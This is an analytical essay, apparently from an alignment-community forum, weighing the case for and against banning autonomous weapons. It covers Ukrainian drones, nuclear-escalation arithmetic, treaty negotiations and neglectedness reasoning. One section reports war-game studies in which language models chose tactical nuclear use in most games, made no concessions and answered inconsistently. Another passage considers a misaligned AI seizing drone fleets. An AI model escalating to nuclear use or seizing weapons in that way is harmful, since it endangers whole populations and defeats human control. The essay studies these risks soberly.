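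It is less clear how autonomous these drones are. CSIS found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that independently finds, selects and attacks targets, and The Decoder put the number of AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine bought in 2024 at only 10,000. By May 2026, however, a weapons expert at the defence-information company Janes was describing something close to full autonomy. He said that Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away, then use AI to direct them onto military targets as they found them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). He didn't say whether anybody approves each attack. If nobody does, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon much like the Harpy, except that it attacks supply trucks instead of radars. That September, *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous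 drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) still described full autonomy as something the two sides were racing towards.

The war has also produced evidence about defence. Ukraine has a network of acoustic stations, costing about $500 each, that covers some 20,000 square kilometres. The stations can detect a drone up to 4.8 kilometres away and report it within 12 seconds. If microdrones flew at 20 km/h, as Bogosian guessed, a city would get about a quarter of an hour's warning, unless the drones were released from a container already inside the city. Jamming, which he also counted on, works less well against a drone that needs no radio link, and this is a large part of why armies want autonomy.

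Russia and Ukraine have used enormous numbers of drones but have killed far fewer than one person per drone. Soldiers hide, spread out and jam the drones' signals, and many drones miss. Civilians in an unprepared city would be far more exposed than soldiers in a trench, so the war doesn't rule out an attack of the kind Aguirre described. But it is a reason to doubt that deaths would grow in proportion to the number of drones once people knew to expect such attacks.

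### What a global catastrophe would take

Killing 100,000 people would be an atrocity on the scale of Hiroshima, but most people in the alignment community rank problems by how likely they are to cause something much worse. Maas and colleagues defined a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. They thought drone swarms were unlikely to cause one in the near future, because swarms had no clear cost advantage over existing weapons and industry couldn't make enough of them.

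Their argument about production now looks weak. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. At Aguirre's success rate, killing a million people would take two million drones, the number Ukraine produced in 2024. Their other doubts are more convincing. Someone would still have to carry the drones to several regions and get them past defences, and a government that wanted to kill a million people would probably already have other ways to do it. They also listed cases they thought needed more study, such as using drones to spread a biological agent or to attack nuclear power stations.

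Turchin asked what it would take for drones to kill everybody, assuming one drone for each of ten billion people. At $30 each, then the price of a small drone with a camera, the drones alone would cost $300 billion. He guessed that a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon, so the price would have to fall to $10 per drone. He thought $1 was also possible, since one model of manufacturing costs predicts that prices fall sevenfold when output rises a thousandfold.

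Turchin set other conditions besides a low price. The drones would need a range of more than 1,000 kilometres, perhaps with larger drones to carry them, and defences would have to lag behind. Superintelligence would have to arrive at least several years after cheap, capable drone brains, or it would be the greater danger. The world would also have to be in a conflict severe enough for some army to build swarms as a strategic weapon that could kill civilians. Turchin put the chance of extinction through drone swarms at about 1%, but didn't explain how he reached that number. He thought it much more likely that drones would contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war also fought with nuclear and biological weapons.

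By 2026 few of these conditions looked close. The Ukrainian guidance module alone costs five to ten times what Turchin allowed for a whole drone, and a Hornet costs 600 times as much for a fraction of the range. Turchin also pointed out that an AI trying to kill people would ordinarily have to find a way to build weapons first. If armies already owned billions of armed drones, an AI or a human hacker would only have to take them over. This gives alignment researchers a reason to care about the size and security of drone armies, though it bears more on how well the drones resist hijacking than on who approves each shot.

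### Why weapons that fight each other are hard to control

Aguirre's argument about war applies to autonomous weapons in general, including those that attack only other machines. A commander wants to know what a weapon will attack and under what conditions. This is hard to predict even without an enemy, because battlefields keep producing situations that were not in the training data.

An intelligent enemy also makes it dangerous for a weapon to be predictable. If a defensive drone always turns left when an interceptor approaches, the enemy will notice after a few encounters and send a second interceptor to the left. If the drone always returns fire, the enemy can provoke it into shooting at whatever stands behind the attacker, including a neutral country's ship. Letting the drone improvise or learn from each encounter can make it harder to exploit, but also makes it harder for its own commander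 to predict.

Speed adds to the problem because, when both sides have weapons that adapt, the side whose weapons react faster has an advantage. Each side will therefore be tempted to remove anything that slows its weapons down, including a pause for human approval. Aguirre expected such weapons to react to one another in ways nobody could foresee, and too fast for anyone to intervene. People have sometimes stopped a crisis by waiting or by doubting their instruments. He feared that armies would come to see such restraint as a weakness an enemy could exploit.

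Engineers can ease the conflict to some extent by making some of a drone's choices random and others fixed, so the LessWrong commenter who compared weapons to computer security had a point. For example, the drone could dodge at random but never fire across a border. Its owner would then know the limits of what it might do, while the enemy still couldn't predict its next move. But an enemy who learned of the border rule could fire from the other side of one, and the army would be under pressure to relax the rule. Limits on one side's weapons also don't control what happens when two systems meet for the first time, since neither army could have tested its own against the other's.

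### Soldiers saved and civilians risked

Even if autonomous weapons make war more likely, they may also keep soldiers out of harm's way, so the two effects have to be set against each other. On balance the weapons cost lives if

r × p × D > L

Here p is the probability of a nuclear war without the weapons, r is the proportion by which the weapons raise that probability, D is the number of people such a war would kill, and L is the number of lives the weapons save in other wars.

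Aguirre put the probability p at between 0.5% and 20% over the next few decades and the death toll D at between 1 and 7 billion. A 10% rise in the probability, say from 5% to 5.5%, would then add between 500,000 and about 150 million deaths on average. Bogosian supplied a figure for L, the lives automation could save. About 87,000 people a year were dying in wars involving states, and if automation cut that by a quarter for thirty years, it would save roughly 650,000 lives.

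Dividing L by p × D gives the break-even point, which is the smallest rise that would cancel out the lives saved:

| Probability of nuclear war without the weapons | 1 billion deaths | 4 billion deaths | 7 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 13% | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 0.65% | 0.16% | 0.09% |
| 20% | 0.33% | 0.08% | 0.05% |

The break-even point runs from about 0.05% to 13% and depends most on the assumed baseline probability of nuclear war. Aguirre's range for that probability spans a factor of 40, while his range for the deaths spans a factor of 7. Someone who thinks nuclear war very unlikely could accept a 10% rise and still conclude that the weapons save lives, while someone who puts the chance at 20% would have to oppose them over a rise too small to detect.

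Bogosian preferred middle values of 10% and 4 billion, which put the break-even point at 0.16%. He conceded that a 10% rise would outweigh the soldiers' lives, but thought a rise that large was too pessimistic. He later conceded that the risk of nuclear escalation mattered much more than some of the direct effects. His estimate of the lives saved, L, makes less difference. Wars have killed more people since he wrote, but doubling L only doubles every number in the table.

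The death toll deserves more doubt than either of them gave it. Maas and colleagues cited an estimate that the American war plan of 1962, which called for using the entire arsenal, would have killed 285 million people in the targeted countries. Estimates in the billions include deaths from famine after smoke from burning cities dims the sun, and scientists still argue about how severe these effects would be. With 285 million deaths and a baseline of 0.5%, the break-even point rises to 46%.

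Asking how much probability the weapons would add in absolute terms avoids the uncertainty about the baseline. With a billion deaths, the weapons would have to add 0.065 percentage points over thirty years, or about one chance in 1,500. With 7 billion, they would have to add about one chance in 11,000. This is the better question for anyone who thinks the weapons would create new crises rather than make every existing crisis a little worse.

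These probabilities are very small, which helps Aguirre's case, but the same arithmetic applies if the weapons make nuclear war less likely. If they lowered the chance of nuclear war by one in 1,500, they would save as many lives as Bogosian hoped to save among soldiers, and a ban would be a terrible mistake. So the calculation is good evidence that escalation matters more than soldiers' lives, but it doesn't show whether the weapons make escalation more or less likely.

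### Whether the weapons make war more likely

Bogosian thought military incidents would be less likely to escalate if fewer people died at the start. One suggestive case is from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone and Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said the strike would have killed an estimated 150 people and was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have gone ahead if a crew had died.

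Simmons-Edler and colleagues start from the same fact, that fewer soldiers die, and expect more wars. A government that sends machines faces less opposition at home, so it can more easily attack a weaker country or risk a small clash with an equal. They assume for the sake of argument that the weapons would obey the laws of war and kill no more civilians than soldiers do. They argue that the problem grows as the weapons improve, because better weapons replace more soldiers. A weaker country that can't kill the invader's troops may also turn to terrorism.

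The two effects could easily occur together, with more clashes but a smaller chance that each one escalates. If autonomous weapons tripled the number of clashes between nuclear powers and halved the chance that each one escalated, the overall risk would go up by half. If they only doubled the number of clashes, the risk would stay the same. Nobody has good estimates of either quantity.

Aguirre also expected it to be harder to tell who had sent an autonomous weapon. Bogosian replied that uncertainty about the culprit might delay retaliation, and asked how the weapons could be so dangerous and yet seem so safe to the people using them. But a leader could wrongly think an attack is safe because no pilots are at risk and nobody can prove who ordered it, and a rival could then blame the wrong country and strike back.

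### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both models in a game assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move, then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match it. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

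Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing. Full strategic war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule that occasionally replaced a player's move with a more extreme one to imitate an accident. Only the player whose move was replaced could tell that it was an accident, so the opponent saw a deliberate attack. A government fired on by a drone in error would be in much the same position.

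GPT-5.2 changed most under deadlines, using tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline, compared with 17% of its open-ended games. Payne warns that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, the result fits Aguirre's worry about weapons that leave less time to decide.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI, got much milder answers in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the wording and the country being advised. They put every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model. Every model chose actual use less than 2% of the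 time, and Claude never chose it.

Part of the gap between the studies comes from how they count nuclear use. Payne counts the games that included it at any point, and his games averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so in about a quarter of such games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up. In Payne's games a model could lose, and it remembered how its opponent had behaved, whereas the models in the benchmark answered one multiple-choice question at a time. Results that depend so much on the design are a poor guide to what any model would do in a real crisis.

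The models' inconsistency is more useful for Aguirre's argument. A model gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation question only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Answers also varied with the country being advised. Nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States, although Jensen and colleagues note that some such differences may reflect real strategy. The models were already hard to predict for the people questioning them, even though nobody had designed them to be unpredictable to an enemy.

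None of this evidence comes from testing an autonomous weapon. The software in a Hornet recognises trucks and doesn't make decisions about nuclear strategy. Neither study compared the models with people, so neither can show that a human adviser would be calmer. According to Payne, an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive than national-security experts. The evidence is therefore a reason to keep language models away from decisions about escalation, but only a weak reason to think that drones will start wars.

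### The links with nuclear weapons

Maas and colleagues reached a similar view of where the danger lies. They judged that military AI was much more likely to cause a global catastrophe through its links with nuclear weapons than through drone swarms, and described six ways in which it could happen:

- A state could let AI authorise a launch or choose the targets.
- AI could speed up a conflict, or leaders could believe that it had, so that they decided in a hurry.
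- AI could fail in a system that nuclear forces depend on, such as the power grid.
- False information made with AI could mislead leaders during a crisis.
- Hackers could use AI to attack nuclear command systems, perhaps to provoke a war between two other countries.
- AI could make a country's nuclear forces easier to find, so that it feared losing them and was tempted to fire first.

They thought few states were interested in automating a launch outright, though the Soviet Union came close. Its Perimeter system, once switched on in a crisis, could launch the country's missiles almost automatically if sensors detected a nuclear attack and contact with the Kremlin was lost. A few human operators remained in the chain. According to Jensen and colleagues, all the nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel, seven of the nine, have now said in some form that humans will keep control of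 any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Autonomous weapons belong on this list mainly because they act quickly and can search for hidden forces. Cheap naval drones that followed missile submarines could alarm the submarines' owner even if the drones were unarmed, and a treaty that only required a person to approve each attack would still allow them. A treaty could reduce the danger Aguirre described, that machines start fighting each other before anyone decides to fight, if it kept such machines away from rival nuclear forces or required a person's approval before they fired. It would do little about forged intelligence, hacked command systems or a failed power grid. An alignment researcher who found the nuclear argument convincing might therefore do more good by working on AI in nuclear command and early warning than on rules for drones.

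## The case against: the weapons may save lives and a treaty may fail

Kyle Bogosian thought in 2017, and more tentatively in 2019, that autonomous weapons were more likely to do good than harm. He concluded that nobody should spend effort opposing them, though he allowed that a reasonable person could be neutral. He also concluded that anyone who still wanted to stop them should work directly for an international treaty instead of turning Western opinion against the weapons.

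### Whether it matters who kills

Many opponents think it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill someone, because a machine has no moral judgement and nobody can hold it responsible. Bogosian replied in his 2017 post, *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, that they were comparing the machine with an imaginary soldier. He described how his own branch, the field artillery, works. An officer tells an observer to request fire. A fire direction centre checks the coordinates for friendly troops and civilians, then sends the firing angle to the gun crew. Everyone follows a procedure written beforehand, and nobody stops to consider whether the killing is right. Infantry soldiers memorise rules of engagement, and they often fire at a position rather than at a person they have picked out.

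Responsibility works in a similar way. When soldiers kill the wrong people, the blame often falls on a commander whose procedures were bad. Bogosian listed others a court could punish after a machine's mistake, including the maintenance crew, the officials who bought the weapon and its manufacturer. A commenter doubted that courts would punish them, since the cluster bombing of Laos had led to no major trials. Bogosian answered that if there is so little accountability now, autonomous weapons would not reduce it much.

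His account of the artillery does not mention that the observer, the fire direction centre and the gun crew can each refuse an order to shell a crowd, even if they rarely do. Aguirre feared losing this safeguard.

Zając (2024), a Polish philosopher, defends a view like Bogosian's in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*. Critics say that even a weapon that fully obeys the laws of war violates the dignity of the soldiers it kills, but Zając finds that they never specify which duty to those soldiers it has broken. He thinks a duty to show more mercy than the law requires would protect enemy fighters at the expense of the people they go on to attack. This dispute matters less on the Effective Altruism Forum than in the Geneva talks. Bogosian assumed that most of his readers judged actions by their results. Aguirre thinks that letting machines decide to kill is a deep moral error,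 but he did not rest his case on that.

### Soldiers' lives and lawful conduct

Machines can replace soldiers who would otherwise die. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that governments will start more wars for this reason. Bogosian found this worry suspiciously selective, because the same reasoning would count against body armour. In 2019 he calculated how many more wars would cancel the benefit. If half of the people killed in a war are civilians, replacing every soldier with a machine halves the deaths, so wars would have to become more than twice as frequent before total deaths rose. If three-quarters are civilians, a one-third increase in wars would cancel the benefit. He thought even that increase unlikely, because a government with a fully automated army would still be putting its own civilians at risk.

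This calculation assumes that both sides automate. By Bogosian's figures, the Iraq War killed about 4,800 coalition soldiers, 35,000 Iraqi fighters and 100,000 Iraqi civilians. If the coalition alone had used machines, about 4,800 of those roughly 140,000 lives would have been saved, and a 4% rise in the number of such wars would have cancelled the gain. Bogosian accepted that the worry made more sense for wars like this. But he thought Western efforts to stabilise a country did good at least half the time, so having more of them might not be bad. Readers who disagree with him about Iraq and Afghanistan will reach a different conclusion, whatever their view of autonomous weapons.

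He also pointed out that a ban on autonomy would not remove the temptation, because remotely piloted drones keep soldiers just as safe. Aguirre conceded most of this for the United States in a footnote to *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, except in the rare cases when an enemy blocks the signal. Such cases are common in Ukraine, so a ban would limit this kind of war more than either of them expected, and armies would be more reluctant to accept it.

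Bogosian was less confident that machines would fight lawfully, though he expected them to do slightly better than people. They don't get angry or tired, they have no desire to rape, and a government can set their rules centrally. He argued that no army would field a weapon that couldn't tell its own side's uniforms from the enemy's, and that a machine that could do this could also tell a uniform from civilian clothes. That may be true of two uniformed armies in open country, but it helps much less with fighters who wear no uniform or soldiers trying to surrender. Armies also have a stronger reason to protect their own troops than to protect foreign civilians. Bogosian urged extra caution about using the weapons against insurgents.

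Bogosian's one worked example is the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends warships. It had killed two people in accidents. Incidents on four American ships that carried it had killed 71 of about 1,000 crew members. Bogosian calculated that manual guns would have required 36 more sailors on those ships, and that 2.5 of them would have died at the same rate. The estimated net saving from automation is therefore half a life, which is too small to show much. The Phalanx is also the kind of defensive weapon that Aguirre did not want to ban.

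A commenter in 2017 was more worried about rare, very large accidents. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another and American share prices fell by about 10% within minutes, then recovered in less than an hour. Autonomous weapons might similarly make fewer small mistakes than soldiers but occasionally start a war. Bogosian replied that armies automate slowly. Since the Second World War, tank crews had shrunk only from six people to four, and destroyer crews from 350 to 250. Those figures are a poor guide to the pace of automation after Ukraine's two million drones in one year. By 2019 he accepted that escalation would probably get worse, and even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war could outweigh all the soldiers' lives he hoped to save.

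### Who has to prove their case

Because so much is uncertain, the argument often depends on who has to prove what. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, an exchange of comments under Aguirre's post, Bogosian said critics had to show that designers would make the weapons less ethical than the alternatives. Aguirre thought that anyone who creates a new system for killing people has to show that it is legal.

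Zając divides the burden of proof between supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. Supporters must show, through realistic tests of each design, that a weapon can obey the laws of war, and he suspects that many designs based on machine learning would fail. But he rejects the claim that every possible autonomous weapon must break the law, since a single counterexample would refute it. He offers the example of an unmanned fighter that attacks only aircraft inside a zone closed to civilian traffic.

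For all other objections, he puts the burden of proof on those who want a ban, because they are asking governments to give up a means of protecting their citizens. He thinks their best argument is the one about nuclear stability, but it would justify banning only the types of weapon that threaten nuclear forces. He is less impressed by the argument about terrorists and dictators, who already ignore the law and could build crude killer robots whatever other states agree.

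Zając is most persuasive when he argues against one country giving up the weapons alone. He says it would be dangerous to ask this of Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea. An effective treaty would also limit the weapons their enemies could use, so joining it would be a much smaller sacrifice.

### Stigma and disarming alone

Bogosian made a similar complaint about campaigns against the weapons, saying that most of the campaigning took place in Western democracies. His main example was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that provided targeting data for strikes that people still supervised. Google left it after its employees protested, and eleven of them resigned. Fifty-seven scientists also called for a boycott of a South Korean university over its military AI centre, although the university denied working on autonomous weapons. Bogosian feared that such campaigns would weaken the countries he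 most wanted to be strong. China and Russia might then become more confident of keeping up and have less reason to accept a treaty.

Bogosian told Aguirre that stigmatising the weapons in English-speaking countries amounted to asking those countries to disarm first. Aguirre found this strange. He said a government has to see a weapon as a problem, and be willing in principle to do without it, before it can agree with others to give it up. Bogosian mostly accepted this and said he had been thinking of campaigners who, before any agreement exists, tell people not to build the weapons. He added that a government also has to be willing to build a weapon if it wants to pressure a rival to give it up.

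The history of biological weapons gives some support to both, since the United States renounced them before there was a treaty and the Soviet Union cheated after signing it. The United States could take the risk of giving them up because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that expects to need autonomous weapons against an invasion may not be able to take that risk. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI position on autonomous weapons* itself attributes governments' resistance to a fear of losing their strategic superiority, and stigma at home does not reduce that fear.

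### Whether rivals would sign and comply

In Rohin Shah's newsletter in January 2021, Nicholas raised doubts that were mainly about whether a treaty could work. It might weaken only the states that signed, and cheating would be harder to detect than a nuclear programme, because a country may only need new software to turn drones it already has into autonomous weapons, while a nuclear bomb requires large plants to make the material.

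A LessWrong commenter argued that people who write navigation software for military drones are doing the same work as university laboratories, makers of farm drones and Amazon, and probably doing it less well. Cheating may therefore be even easier, since there is no obvious technical barrier between the legal product and the banned one. Aguirre agreed that determined people would get hold of such weapons, but he saw a huge difference between amateurs or secret programmes and an open arms race among major powers. A treaty could still prevent that race if cheats had to keep their programmes small enough to hide, but it would fail if they could secretly prepare the software and then install it on a whole fleet when war came.

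It may be impossible to tell from an attack whether someone broke the rules. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in a particular strike. In 2026, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, described early reports that a new Ukrainian drone locks onto soldiers' faces and then fires. Someone who found the wreckage might struggle to tell whether an operator had approved the shot.

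The CCW's review conference in November 2026 gave more reason to doubt that every major power would sign a treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, and the convention's consensus rule lets any of its 128 members block a decision (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an agreement instead (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Government experts now have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

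Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states at the UN General Assembly had called for negotiations a month earlier (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Those states could write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did. But without the main military powers, it would be the kind of partial treaty that worried Nicholas.

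Nicholas also wasn't sure that the weapons would make war more likely. Soldiers bear most of the risk in war today, while the leaders who start it are often well protected. Those leaders might become more cautious if weapons could find and kill them individually. Rivals might also deter each other if they could reliably trace attacks. Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, linked to a post he had liked that argued against a ban. He still did not see such work as obviously good, but thought that Aguirre had "meaningfully moved the debate forward". That is modest praise, because the debate has so few written arguments. Neither reviewer suggested that alignment researchers should change what they worked on.

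### Whether any rule would help

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had criticised the Outer Space Treaty there, asked whether there was a rule worth signing. A law has to be fairly simple and withstand people who look for loopholes, so he thought it plausible that every law on autonomous weapons would be a bad idea. He complained that FLI treated it as obvious that a good law existed, but didn't say where its limits should be or when it would do harm. He believed most laws do more harm than good, so he wanted campaigners to meet a much higher standard of proof than usual.

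FLI's viral campaigns with satirical videos made him more suspicious, because they did not convince him that anyone had seriously considered how a law could backfire. He compared FLI's writing to that of the environmental movement, which he blamed for much harmful regulation, and said that past campaigners had often slid into exaggeration and deception. He feared that a poor campaign on autonomous weapons would also lose FLI trust it needed for AI safety laws. However, the only loss of trust he described was his own, and neither he nor Aguirre had evidence about how officials had reacted.

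Aguirre replied that having no policy is usually a policy too. Social media, for example, developed under an American copyright law that shaped what companies could do. Armies will have some policy on autonomous weapons whether or not outsiders take part, and he expected it to be worse without people who understood the technology. Some of the better policies also depend on other countries, since a state has much less reason to renounce autonomous weapons of mass destruction if its rivals have made no such promise.

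Habryka said that he was objecting to new regulation, and that it isn't hard to tell a world with more of it from a world with less. Aguirre answered that arms-control agreements are promises between states not to build or use certain weapons, so they shouldn't be grouped with rules for industry. Habryka thought the two would fail in similar ways, because both have to be simple, easy to check, and workable between parties that don't trust each other.

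Aguirre was right about the Pentagon, which already has a policy on autonomous weapons and has been under orders since June 2026 to update it. Somebody will write the new version, and it could be better or worse. But that doesn't show that a treaty would be an improvement, which Habryka wanted campaigners to prove.

Some concrete proposals already existed. Aguirre's post linked to recommendations by experts with very different views of the weapons, including Russell and Scharre, though Zając says the recommendations attracted little following. Stop Killer Robots now wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, and the Red Cross asks for much the same. This gives Habryka a rule to examine, but an army could still evade it by having someone press "confirm" for each target, unless the treaty also specified what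 that person had to know and how much time they had to decide.

### Weapons and misaligned AI

Some people in the community think that even a successful treaty would miss the main danger. In another LessWrong discussion, a user proposed that the first step towards alignment was to stop building intelligent machines designed to kill people. Most of the replies were critical. One commenter argued that giving an AI weapons would not decide whether humanity survived. If people could eventually stop an AI that had turned its weapons on them, the commenter reasoned, it was probably never capable of killing everyone, and if they could never stop it, it could have acquired weapons without their help. Bogosian made a similar point in 2017, writing that a superintelligent system could also use persuasion, hacking or biotechnology.

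This argument seems too simple. An AI that could take over an army's drones but could not build its own might still do permanent damage. Even a more capable AI would need time to get weapons, and the user who made the proposal pointed out that this would give people a better chance of catching it. Limits on weapons might therefore give people some time, but they would not give an AI the goals its makers intended.

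The objection refutes the claim that a weapons ban is the first step in alignment, but it is weaker against Aguirre's precedent argument, which treats weapons policy as practice for governing AI. But the same commenter warned that attention is limited, and guessed that people had about six years to put a plan for advanced AI into effect. In a comment on Aguirre's post, a technical safety researcher wrote that it was fairly persuasive but would not affect their own research, because they saw no technical topic especially relevant to the weapons.

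### Antagonising the military

Aguirre dismissed the fear that campaigning would antagonise the American military. He thought officials risked misjudging American interests because they heard too little from people who understood AI. That is a good reason to advise them, but he assumed they would still listen to advisers who also campaigned against their weapons.

How much offence a researcher causes probably depends on what they do. Refusing to work on a Pentagon project, as the Google employees did, is more likely to cause resentment than asking governments to agree on limits. Scharre put his name to the recommendations with Russell despite his Pentagon background. The risk is greater for an organisation that is known for wanting a ban and also needs the Pentagon's help with advanced AI.

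### Work that doesn't require a ban

Several sceptics wanted people to work on autonomous weapons in other ways. Bogosian urged the community to help set safety and ethical standards for military AI. Zając thinks designing rigorous tests should be a focus of the ethics of autonomous weapons, and expects arms companies and armies to press for easier ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would also rather limit the weapons than ban them.

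If Bogosian is right that the weapons save lives, a campaign to ban them would do harm, but it would still be good to help make them reliable and lawful. Nicholas's doubts count against a treaty that needs every military power to join, whereas a single army can adopt better tests without waiting for its rivals. Habryka puts the burden of proof on people who ask for new laws, but he said it was reasonable to try to improve rules that governments would pass anyway. The fear of antagonising the military is mostly a reason to avoid public campaigns, since an army might welcome help with testing.

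The objection about misaligned AI could rule out all of this work for alignment researchers. If a dangerous AI wouldn't need an army's weapons, and if governments would learn little about controlling AI from regulating those weapons, then neither a ban nor better tests for drones would do much for alignment. The work might still save lives, but so might many other things, and alignment researchers would need some reason to think they could add more here than the people already doing it.

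## How neglectedness is calculated, and when a crowded issue still repays work

People who want alignment researchers to leave autonomous weapons to others can argue that the first people to work on a problem take the easiest and most useful tasks. Later arrivals get harder ones, and some only do what somebody else would have done anyway. Childhood vaccination, a standard example, saves lives very cheaply, but governments and large foundations already fund so much of it that a new donor will find the best opportunities gone. Cotton-Barratt (2016), an Oxford researcher who has worked out much of the theory behind this argument, applied it to AI safety in a talk to effective altruists, saying that the first book on superintelligence was "a pretty big deal compared to the 101st".

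In the same talk he separated two questions that people often confuse: how much the world should spend on a problem in total, and where the next person should work. Climate change may deserve a very large share of the world's effort and still be a poor choice for one more person, because so many people already work on it. An alignment researcher could likewise believe that governments should spend far more on controlling autonomous weapons than on alignment research, and still stay in alignment. To change this researcher's mind, someone would have to show that an extra person adds more to weapons policy than to alignment, not just that the weapons are terrible.

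### The three factors

Effective altruists usually compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. In *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, Wiblin (2016) says he believes the charity evaluator GiveWell was the first to use these criteria. The careers charity 80,000 Hours adopted them, and William MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* made them better known. The EA Forum's *Neglectedness* page lists a January 2014 essay on the subject by Paul Christiano, who became a prominent alignment researcher, so the alignment community has long known the idea.

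At first the criteria were headings for a qualitative judgement. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived a formula that gave tractability a mathematical meaning. By February 2017, 80,000 Hours had published definitions that multiply together, and *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* credited his work in particular. The current version, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, uses the words "scale" and "solvability" for importance and tractability. The three definitions are:

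- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in effort
- neglectedness = % increase in effort ÷ extra person

When we multiply the three factors, both percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra person. The same calculation works for extra dollars. Suppose that 100 people work on a problem, that 1% more effort would solve another 0.1% of it, and that solving 1% would save 1,000 lives. One more person would be a 1% increase, which would solve 0.1% of the problem and save 100 lives. If 1,500 people worked on it and nothing else changed, one more person would be a 0.067% increase and would save about seven lives.

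80,000 Hours scores importance, neglectedness and tractability, adding two points for every tenfold increase, so that people can add the scores instead of multiplying. In its tables, importance can vary by a factor of 100 million, neglectedness by a million and tractability by 10,000. The number of people already working on a problem can therefore matter a great deal.

### Logarithmic returns

The formula doesn't assume anything about what happens as more people join, but someone has to estimate tractability at the current level of effort, and that is hard. A common shortcut is to assume that the benefit grows with the logarithm of effort:

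B = I × ln(R)

Here B is the benefit, R is the effort so far and I is the importance of the problem. Every doubling of effort then brings the same gain, so going from 10 people to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The gain from one more person is the slope of the curve:

dB/dR = I ÷ R

The usual rule is that the marginal value of work on a problem equals the problem's importance divided by the effort already spent on it. This assumes the problems being compared are equally tractable. If they aren't, each result has to be multiplied by the problem's tractability.

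Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, tried to explain why the curve should have this shape. He treated a field as a collection of separate problems whose difficulty spans several powers of ten, and assumed that the harder ones are no more valuable than the easier ones. People who start with the easy problems will find about as many that take 10 to 100 days as take 100 to 1,000, but the second group will take ten times as much work for the same benefit. He thought this could describe lobbying for related policy changes as well as research. He cited American drug approvals as evidence, since they came at a roughly steady pace while spending on drug development grew exponentially, though he acknowledged there might be other reasons for this.

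His argument doesn't work if one problem is worth far more than all the others, which may be true in weapons policy if most of the good depends on a single treaty. It is also less reliable for young fields. Cotton-Barratt mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields but followed a square root in new ones. With a square root, the next person in a field of 10,000 adds a tenth as much as the next person in a field of 100, whereas the logarithmic rule gives a hundredth.

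### An invented example

Suppose that one issue is ten times as important as another, and that 1,500 people work on the larger issue and 100 on the smaller one. These numbers are invented and don't describe any real field. An extra person adds 10 ÷ 1,500 = 0.0067 to the larger issue and 1 ÷ 100 = 0.010 to the smaller one, so the smaller issue is the better choice. The order changes with the headcounts:

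| People on the larger issue | People on the smaller issue | Value of one more on the larger | Value of one more on the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 100 | 0.0067 | 0.0100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 |
| 1,500 | 150 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 1,500 | 300 | 0.0067 | 0.0033 |

Adding fifty people to the smaller issue would cancel its advantage. After that, ten of every eleven newcomers should join the larger issue, because under this rule people are best divided in proportion to importance. For the original 1,600 people, that means about 1,455 on the larger issue and 145 on the smaller, so only 45 would need to move to the smaller one. An individual might reasonably choose the smaller issue, but a movement that sent everyone there would soon be making a mistake. 80,000 Hours similarly advises that a large group should probably spread out over several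 problems and consider who is comparatively best at what.

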